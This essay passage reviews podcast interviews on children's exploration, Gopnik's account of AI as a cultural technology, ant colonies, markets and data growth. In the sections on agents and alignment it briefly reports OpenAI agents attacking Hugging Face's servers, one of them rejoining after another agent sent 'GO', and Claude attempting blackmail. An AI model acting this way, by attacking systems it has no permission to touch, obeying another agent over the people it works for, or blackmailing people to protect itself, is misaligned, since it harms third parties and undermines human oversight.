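The odds of choosing the true rule over a simpler one were about ten times as high for the youngest children as for adults. The children were more willing to lose stickers, but they don't seem to have started with more open minds, since their guesses about the blocks were much the same as the adults'. In a last experiment, the researchers showed people a fixed set of blocks instead of letting them choose, and what people saw mattered far more than their age. When the set included all four kinds, 59% of children and 43% of adults found the true rule. When it left out one of the informative kinds, only 16% of children and 6% of adults did.

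A small calculation shows when the risk was worth taking. Suppose $n$ blocks of an untried kind are still to come, and a player thinks the chance that they are zaffs is $p$. If they are, trying the first one leads to a gain of $n$ stars. If they aren't, the player loses two stars and avoids the rest. On average the test pays when

$$np - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{2}{n+2}.$$

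A chance of one in three is enough with four blocks to come, but with one block left it takes two in three. The longer a discovery can be useful, the more sense it makes to risk a loss to make it, which is a good reason to explore early in life. This also fits what Gopnik told Garfield about adversity. Children who get signals that life will be short, or that nobody will look after them, seem to shift sooner from exploring to exploiting. She was then working on this with the biologist Willem Frankenhuis, and their paper appeared in 2023, according to her own list, *Alison Gopnik Theoretical and Review Papers*.

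But the children did not win, and Gopnik admits in *Why Children Learn Better Than Adults*, her Wall Street Journal column about the experiment, that they learned more "but at a cost". A player who tried each kind of block once and then avoided the bad one would have finished with 14 stars, well above the average for any age group. The youngest children kept putting losing blocks on the machine even after the researchers had told them the rule and demonstrated it. They avoided only 43% of those blocks, while adults avoided 93%. The children had nothing left to find out by then, so some of what looks like exploration may be the pleasure of making the machine do something. The children's rule was also fragile, since they did not clearly do better than adults when the blocks were blue instead of yellow. By Mitchell's standard, a rule that doesn't hold when the colour changes is hardly a concept.

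Other laboratories have found similar age differences. Nussenbaum and Martin (2023) describe growing evidence that children explore more than adults, and say the cause of the later shift is unclear.

Garfield wondered whether science as a whole had fallen into a learning trap, and mentioned a paper by Johan Chu and James Evans on slow progress in large fields. Gopnik said science alternates between wide searches, which include what Thomas Kuhn called paradigm shifts, and long periods of filling in details. She said society supports scientists much as a hive feeds its scouts. But she did not want four-year-olds in charge, and thought writers and scientists undervalue people who are good at logistics.

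### Language models as a cultural technology

Gopnik said that the debate over whether ChatGPT was an intelligent agent rested on a bad way of thinking about it. She considers it a cultural technology, her term for a means of passing on what other people know, such as writing, print or libraries. A language model is trained on the writing of a huge number of people and makes it available to whoever asks, which she described as "crowdsourcing what the humans already know".

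Gopnik did not mean that language models were unimportant. In the eighteenth century, cheaper printing allowed almost anyone to publish a pamphlet. Pamphlets spread the ideas behind the American Revolution, but in France they also carried far more libel and obscenity than Twitter does. Gopnik made an exception for robotics. A robot with eyes and claws that acts on the world seemed to her closer to real intelligence, though robots still couldn't do some simple things that people can.

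Gopnik later developed the argument with a political scientist, a statistician and a sociologist in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), which adds markets and bureaucracies to the list of comparisons. A price summarizes many facts about a product's supply and demand, and buyers can act on it without knowing those facts. A large model likewise compresses a body of text, losing some detail, and lets people do new things with the result, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. Gopnik and her colleagues describe an intelligent agent as one that perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its model of that world and invents new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could never do this, but they say that making language models bigger won't achieve it.

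Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, defines a technology as cultural if it changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. Steam engines are not cultural technologies by this definition, although they changed culture enormously.

According to the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik also compares AI to stone soup, and thinks people wrongly imagine it as a golem, the clay creature of legend that comes to life and runs out of control. In the stone soup tale, travellers promise to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour. The algorithm is the stone, and the villagers are the people who wrote the text, rated the answers and thought up the prompts.

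The economist Tyler Cowen pressed her on this in October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. He said that reasoning models were already proving theorems and could solve economics problems he had just made up. Gopnik replied that the web contains patterns of reasoning as well as facts, and that a model can pick up the steps someone took on one problem and reproduce them on another. She asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knows more. She said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and discovered something nobody around it knew. Cowen said that this was already happening in biology. She remained sceptical, but said "we don't know" and that people would see what happened.

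### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November. Nobody had known either proof, so the claim that language models only gather what people already know is now false.

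Gopnik had partly given it up by the time she spoke to Cowen, because a model that applies old patterns of reasoning to a new problem can reach an answer that is in no library. Her allies have since made this their central argument. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) borrow the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which is alive and restless, and intellect, the knowledge that people have fixed in writing. They combine it with Albert Lord's research on illiterate Yugoslav singers, who performed epics lasting many hours without memorising them, putting each performance together from stock characters, phrases and scenes. On this view, a language model does the same with everything ever written, including mathematics, and an agent tries out the combinations and uses the results to decide what to do next. In mathematics,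 the agent can submit its attempts to Lean, a computer language that checks proofs.

The mathematician Nestor Guillen makes a similar argument from inside the field. Before the Riemann proof, Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, asked what it would mean if a language model answered that question and the Navier–Stokes one. He thought mathematicians could take communal pride in it, because the model would be drawing on what they had built together. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had announced a related result, obtained with Levent Alpöge, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Guillen took this as support for his view. (Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of serious misconduct.)

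This is a good account of where the ability comes from, but it doesn't separate machines from people. Human mathematicians also combine ideas they learned from others, as Buckmaster did with Córdoba's, and we don't call them cultural technologies. Lean also weakens the 2025 argument by Farrell and colleagues that large models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply generate text. Even if a model has no such conception, an agent that has to revise its proof until Lean accepts it is producing text under a strict test of truth.

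Idrissi (2026), a working mathematician, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he lets models try to prove whole theorems, but that they need considerable supervision. He asks two or three other models to find the mistakes in a promising argument, then reads it critically himself, because their agreement doesn't show that it is correct.

Gopnik's best remaining reply is probably that children learn by experimenting. A two-year-old learns by banging a spoon on an avocado, but a system can find a proof without touching the physical world, because a proof is itself a text. The proofs are therefore little evidence about that kind of learning. GPT-6 Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games is somewhat better evidence, since it had to experiment. Still, those games are small worlds on a screen, where a wrong move breaks nothing and the player can try again at once.

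Her other claim, that language models aren't agents, has held up less well. Shalizi and Farrell describe an attack by OpenAI's agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent apparently paused when it realised what it was taking part in, then rejoined after another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. They explain this as a story that switched to a different track. That may be right, but a company under attack needs the same defences whether it faces an agent or a storybook that acts like one. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues had complained that talk of superintelligent agents distracts people from the real problems, but agents that can attack a company are now one of those problems, even if they aren't superintelligent.

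### Artists, grandchildren and circuit breakers

Some of Garfield's artist friends thought that image generators were threatening their livelihoods, while others were excited. Gopnik said that an artist her brother knew liked the image generator DALL-E because it immediately showed her which clichés to avoid. That helps an established artist, but not one who makes a living from routine illustration. The 2025 article discusses the money more directly. People who produce information and the companies that distribute it need each other, but each side profits when the other gets less, and a few companies own the largest models. Farrell and colleagues warn that those companies may keep the gains at everyone else's expense.

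Garfield also asked Gopnik what she recommended for her grandchildren. She described a study in which people judged a technology to be more harmful if they thought it was invented after they were born. She added that old media rarely disappear, as theatre survived film and film survived television. Her grandchildren read books, play instruments and play *Fortnite*, and she expected them to use something like GPT soon without thinking of it as new. Garfield took this to mean she wasn't worried, but she later corrected him, saying "of course you have to worry".

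Garfield's most speculative question began with David Krakauer's remark that in modern life culture learns ever faster than individuals, who fall further behind. Garfield connected this with Caleb Scharf's dataome, all the information that humans store outside their bodies, and asked whether people were becoming more childlike in order to keep up. Gopnik said she was torn, and instead discussed what societies do when a technology gets ahead of them. She doubted that the present was exceptional. Someone born in 1820 lived to see railways, steamships and the telegraph, which she considered a bigger change in daily experience than anything computers had brought. Her judgement was reasonable in January 2023 but is harder to defend now.

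Editors, journalists and newspapers came after the pamphlets and gave readers some reason to trust what they read. Electricity can burn a house down, so insurers insisted on circuit breakers. Twitter and Facebook had no comparable safeguards yet, and Gopnik stressed that people would have to work hard to create them. Garfield mentioned research by Matthew Jackson on slowing disinformation by limiting how often people can share a post. Gopnik mentioned experiments by David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, in which people shared less misinformation if they first had to rate the accuracy of a post.

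This is harder than the comparison with electricity suggests. A circuit breaker works because a dangerous fault has a simple physical sign, too much current, but no such sign distinguishes a false post from a true one. Jackson's limit on sharing avoids this problem by ignoring content, so it would also slow down true posts.

Gopnik put more weight on who pays. She suspected that Wikipedia is mostly good because it is a non-profit, and said that public broadcasters have generally produced better information than commercial networks. She would like to see some cultural technologies run like public libraries or utilities rather than as "a big advertising agency". Garfield pointed out that the economist Diane Coyle had argued for something similar on an earlier episode.

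### Alignment as caregiving

At the end Garfield, who had a three-year-old and a one-year-old, said he felt like basalt next to their molten lava, and asked Gopnik where she was still molten. She named caregiving, and said it might bear on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals fit human ones. People would have to give an intelligent system autonomy as well as the structure and nurture to turn out well.

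Gopnik explains the idea at more length in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science. The usual plan is to build a machine that learns what people want and helps them get it. But people often don't know what they want, or want conflicting things, such as writing a column and scrolling through bad news. A truly intelligent system would also need to change its goals when the world changed. Parents have always had to deal with this, because they pass on their values to children who will live in a different world and may reject some of them. On the whole it has worked, "at least, so far".

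Gopnik (2023) later argued in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* that care is one-sided by nature, whereas most theories of morality and economics begin with independent people who trade favours. The carer has abilities or resources that the other person lacks, and uses them to help that person reach goals that may conflict with the carer's own. This work led to a research project at Stanford and a special issue of *Dædalus*, in which Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in *Introduction*, call this basic human capacity "oddly invisible" in the social sciences. Gopnik told Cowen that care doesn't even show up in GDP. In July 2026 she returned to machines with *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026), which discusses the story of a digital child alongside those of the golem and the stone soup.

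Comparing alignment to parenting helps counter the idea that alignment means obedience, since good parents can have children who disagree with them. But the comparison has serious gaps as a safety plan. Evolution gives babies much the same needs and feelings as their parents. Children also stay weak for years, so their early mistakes do little damage, and a teenager who rejects the family's values is still one person among billions. An AI system could have very different motives, run as thousands of copies and become more capable than its carers. Gopnik's model depends on the carer being stronger, and it gives little guidance for when the AI is.

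It is also hard to reconcile with her view that current AI is like a library, which nobody can raise. She avoids the problem by reserving care for genuinely autonomous systems, which she expected to be far in the future. Shalizi and Farrell scorn people who hope to instil values in today's AI while it is young, as Aristotle tried to do with Alexander the Great. They say that a model has absorbed stories of every kind and can switch between roles. When Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival. On Shalizi and Farrell's account, the closest a developer can come to raising a model is choosing its training text and the roles it is trained to play.

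## Markets, ant colonies and data as forms of intelligence

In a Complexity Podcast interview, Garfield suggested to Mitchell that capitalism might be a form of AI. He was thinking of companies and other institutions that people put into an environment of incentives, where they adapt under pressure as organisms do. After Mitchell objected that "intelligence" was too poorly defined, Garfield weakened his own case by saying that a market lacks the rich social feedback it would need to develop a model of itself.

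Part of his question doesn't require a definition: whether a group solves problems that no single member solves ("collective intelligence"), and whether the group then changes how its members behave. Over the next three years, Garfield asked versions of this question to people who study ants, economies and information.

### Ants without orders

Garfield interviewed the Stanford biologist Deborah Gordon in the 2021 episode *Deborah Gordon on Ant Colonies as Distributed Computers*. In an extract replayed in his farewell episode, she recalled that in the 1980s most biologists thought genes fixed each ant's task, so a colony could forage more only by having more foragers. Gordon found that ants switch tasks, and that harvester ants doing other work become foragers when extra food appears. Honeybees do move from nest work to foraging as they age, but she said people had bred them for this.

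The switching needs no supervisor. Gordon writes in *Collective Work and Play in Ant Colonies* that no ant can assess what needs to be done, and that each one responds to the ants it meets. Harvester ants live in the desert, where a forager loses water while it searches and the colony gets water back from the fats in the seeds. Sending out many ants when seeds are scarce therefore wastes water. Gordon explains in a talk that meetings between returning and outgoing foragers, often a brief touch of the antennae, set the level of foraging.

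This works because a forager usually stays out until it finds a seed. When seeds are plentiful, foragers return quickly, so ants waiting in the nest meet more of them, and each meeting makes a waiting ant more likely to leave. In 2012 Gordon and two colleagues modelled the process with a single variable, the rate at which ants leave. Each returning forager raises the rate, each departure lowers it, and it falls when no foragers return. The rate follows the supply of seeds, although no ant has measured it. Computers on the internet similarly send data faster when acknowledgements return quickly.

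A colony therefore solves a problem that no single ant solves. Gordon's long-term study also found that how well a colony produces new colonies depends on how it regulates foraging. Colonies with bad foraging rules have been dying out for some 130 million years. Markets have no such history because they don't have offspring. A trader's habits survive if they make the trader money, regardless of their effect on the market.

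In another extract, the economist W. Brian Arthur described Kristian Lindgren's simulation of this kind of selection. Strategies competed at the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Winning strategies reproduced, and some mutated to remember more of their opponent's past moves. One strategy would dominate for a long time until a deeper one ended its dominance. Some dominant strategies did badly against copies of themselves and needed weaker ones to beat. The strategies became more sophisticated, although the population as a whole had no goal.

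### How a summary can shape a group

Garfield relied on a paper by the SFI biologist Jessica Flack, *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, to explain how a group influences its members. Coarse-graining means replacing details with a summary, as a temperature summarises the motion of countless molecules. Downward causation means that a whole affects its parts, which sounds mysterious because the whole consists only of those parts. Flack argues that this happens because the members carry a summary of the group in their heads and act on it.

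Flack studied pigtailed macaques. After two monkeys have fought several times, the usual loser starts silently baring its teeth at the other in peaceful moments, which signals that it will give way. From many such signals, the monkeys can judge how much power each of them has. Power changes slowly, so it is a better guide to what will happen next than the noisy outcomes of frequent fights. Monkeys that act on these judgments pick different fights. A few become so powerful that they can break up other monkeys' fights at little risk. In 2006 Flack, Krakauer and two colleagues reported that when they temporarily removed some of these powerful males, the remaining monkeys had fewer and less varied partners for grooming and play. This shows that the peacekeepers matter, but it supports the idea about summaries only indirectly.

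Prices work in a similar way, since traders respond to a price and change it by trading. The farewell episode included an extract from J. Doyne Farmer, who built a model market with Maarten Scholl and Anisoara Calinescu. It has noise traders, who buy and sell more or less at random, value investors, who look for underpriced assets, and trend followers, who buy whatever has been rising. Profitable strategies gain more money to trade with, so they move prices more. When all three earn the same return, each strategy's return would fall if its own wealth grew and rise if the others' wealth grew, which tends to keep them in balance. But the model market can drift far from that balance and become volatile without any outside news.

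I find no plausible goal to assign to such a market.

The traders have opposing aims, none of them wants the volatility, and nothing in the market monitors its overall condition and corrects it. This is a reason not to treat a market as an agent with plans, but it doesn't rule out collective problem solving, since an ant colony also has no model of itself and still finds food. A company is a better candidate for an agent because it has accounts, a budget and a board that can change course, although people still do most of the thinking. Garfield grouped companies and markets together in his question, but the analogy is much stronger for companies.

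### The singularity of 1918 and the electricity bill

In the episode *Caleb Scharf on The Ascent of Information*, Garfield brought up *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post by Cosma Shalizi, later one of Gopnik's co-authors on cultural technologies. The singularity is a supposed point at which technology advances so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Shalizi argues that it has already happened, in the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, daily life changed beyond recognition, and old limits of space and time fell away. Markets and bureaucracies became vast systems for processing information, with a drive to expand and no regard for the people in them.

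Shalizi doesn't go as far as Garfield. He calls these systems "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", and avoids the word "purpose" because it is too human. People did all the inventing in the nineteenth century, and his list leaves out the feature that worries many people about a future singularity: machines that design better machines without human help.

Scharf, an astrobiologist then at Columbia University, liked the argument but put the turning point a few hundred thousand years ago, when people began to rely on information outside their bodies. He thought of the dataome after a day with his family in Stratford-upon-Avon. Shakespeare had been dead for four centuries, but his writings still led millions of people to spend money and energy visiting the town. In *We are our data, our data are us*, Scharf (2021) describes the dataome as a living thing in symbiosis with humans.

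Garfield asked about the burden this places on people, and Scharf began with punched cards. He said the United States made at least 200 billion a year in the mid-1960s. He didn't know what they weighed, but at about 2.4 grams each, a year's cards would weigh nearly half a million tonnes. A standard card held 80 characters, so a year's output could store 16 trillion characters, which now fit on one hard disk. Garfield responded to such gains by citing Jevons's paradox, which holds that when something becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

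Scharf said that people generate 2.5 quintillion bits of data a day, a trillion times everything Shakespeare wrote. This figure is usually given in bytes, which are eight times larger, and in bytes the Shakespeare comparison is right to within a factor of about two. He also said that much of the data ends up in permanent storage, but the research firm IDC estimated that people kept less than 2% of the data created in 2020 into the following year.

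His energy figure is more plausible. He compared the dataome's energy use to the metabolism of 700 million people. At 100 watts each, that is 70 billion watts, or about 610 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 240 to 340 TWh in 2022 and data networks another 260 to 360.

He went on to predict that, without extraordinary gains in efficiency, the digital dataome would within a few decades need as much electricity as the whole world was using then. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency put data centres at about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected about 945 TWh in 2030. That is growth of nearly 15% a year. If it continued, data centres would reach the world's 2024 total of roughly 27,700 TWh after

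$$\frac{\ln(27{,}700/415)}{\ln(1.147)} \approx 31 \text{ years},$$

or in about 2055. So Scharf's forecast is possible, but only if the boom lasts for three decades. The agency's main projection for 2035 is about 1,200 TWh, which implies growth of only 5% a year after 2030, and at that pace it would take until about 2100.

The getAbstract summary of his book gives a more drastic version, in which the dataome grows by 40% a year and data centres consume all the planet's energy by 2040. It gives their power use as 47 billion watts in 2021, when the book appeared. That is 412 TWh a year, almost exactly the agency's figure for 2024, so the starting point was too high, the growth rate was too high, or both.

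High energy use doesn't make the dataome alive, either. Scharf suggested that even deepfakes might serve it, because programs that make them compete with programs that detect them, and both use more energy. But if all growth counts as success for the dataome, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the idea. Scharf also gave a simpler explanation, which is that companies design algorithms that hold people's attention because their employees are trying to make a living.

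His most speculative suggestion was that humans might become the dataome's mitochondria, the structures that supply energy inside complex cells and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. People would lose skills they no longer needed, such as finding their way without a phone, and would supply new ideas, which he suspected algorithms couldn't produce. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that division of labour look doubtful.

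The physicist Geoffrey West used "singularity" in a stricter sense in the farewell episode. In cities, he said, more people means more ideas and wealth per person. Suppose a quantity $N$ grows according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{\beta}, \quad \beta > 1.$$

Then $N$ becomes infinite after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{a(\beta-1)N^{\beta-1}}.$$

Since this can't happen, growth must stall or collapse unless a major innovation starts a new cycle of growth. But $T$ shrinks as $N$ grows, so each innovation has to come sooner than the last. With $\beta = 1.15$, a tenfold increase in $N$ shortens $T$ by about 30%.

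In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, growth began to slow around 1970, mostly because people had fewer children. This fits West's hope that the necessary innovations can be cultural as well as technological, and shows that growth can slow without a collapse.

### When the parts are cleverer than the whole

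Garfield said in the same episode that AI frightens most people because it increasingly determines "the plays that are available to us". Mitchell had given him an example in 2020. Advertisers reduce a person to a list of features, such as age, town and type of car, and show that person what similar people buy. The person buys it and becomes more like the group. Mitchell added that she had been disturbed by how reducible she was.

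This is coarse-graining again, but each macaque forms its own view of who is powerful and can revise it after the next encounter. With an advertising profile, a company holds the data and decides what to use it for, and the person it describes usually can't correct it. So Garfield's fear is reasonable even if neither the market nor the advertising system is intelligent.

Krakauer replied with a comparison to the brain, where single neurons aren't very sophisticated and the nervous system tightly constrains what they do. He said we are now building a new kind of system, in which the units may be as sophisticated as the whole or more so. He didn't say whether he meant people or machines. If he meant people, such systems aren't new, since a stampede or a bank run is less intelligent than almost anyone in it. They are newer for AI agents, programs that can each plan and carry out long tasks and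 that developers now combine into groups.

Examples from biology suggest that smarter individuals can make a group less capable as a whole. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Ricard Solé on Liquid and Solid Brains and Terraforming The Biosphere*, Solé recalled watching army ants in Panama that were blind and individually very dumb but moved through the forest like a single organism. Nearby was a small colony of huge ants with big eyes, each more or less on its own. Solé suspected a general trade-off between individual and collective intelligence but said there was still no theory of it. Garfield mentioned related research by Albert Kao, in which groups are slower to change course when their members have longer memories.

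Experiments with AI agents give this some support. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of teams. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide up. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to help less once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. That threshold has probably moved since 2025, but the result suggests that combining capable agents doesn't reliably produce a more capable group.

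Groups of agents can still develop habits that no member started with. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired copies of a language model and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no indication that it belonged to a larger group. The population nevertheless settled on one name. Some names won far more often than expected by chance, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them, and a minority committed to another name could change the population's choice.

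This is much closer to Gordon's ants than to a mind, because local encounters produce a pattern that then constrains everyone. A developer who tests each agent separately can therefore miss a bias that appears only in the group. The OpenAI agent that rejoined an attack after another agent told it to "GO" may be a more dangerous example of the same problem.

### Synthetic organisms

Late in the farewell episode, Krakauer called Garfield a "high temperature mind", in Gopnik's sense, that constantly looks for connections. He said that some of them are real and "some are not so real from my point of view", but that SFI would have become sclerotic without them. Soon afterwards, Garfield moved within a few sentences from ChatGPT to synthetic organisms, the revival of extinct species and the origin of Covid-19. He worried that systems like ChatGPT might gain access to genetics laboratories, or help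 people who already had access, and that the resulting organisms could reshape the biosphere.

Krakauer replied that he found it ironic that Peter Thiel had named a surveillance company Palantir, after the dangerous seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. He said people seem to take the appetite for control from such stories but not the ethics.

Solé had given a more reassuring answer six months earlier. He hopes to use engineered microbes to protect damaged ecosystems, for example by helping dry soils hold more water. He said the little researchers know suggests that a modified strain released into nature dies at once, because a healthy ecosystem is full of competitors. Rabbits overran Australia only after people had killed the predators and degraded the land. Solé therefore wants to design organisms that depend on other species, so that the ecosystem limits their numbers.

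That argument is sensible for microbes in soil, but it doesn't cover a germ that someone designs to infect people. A crowded city has one abundant species and few natural barriers, so for such a germ it is more like Australia without its predators than like a rainforest.

The connection between language models and new organisms has also become more concrete since 2023. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used Evo, a model trained on DNA instead of text, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. As a precaution, Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its original training data. Other developers would have to choose to do the same.
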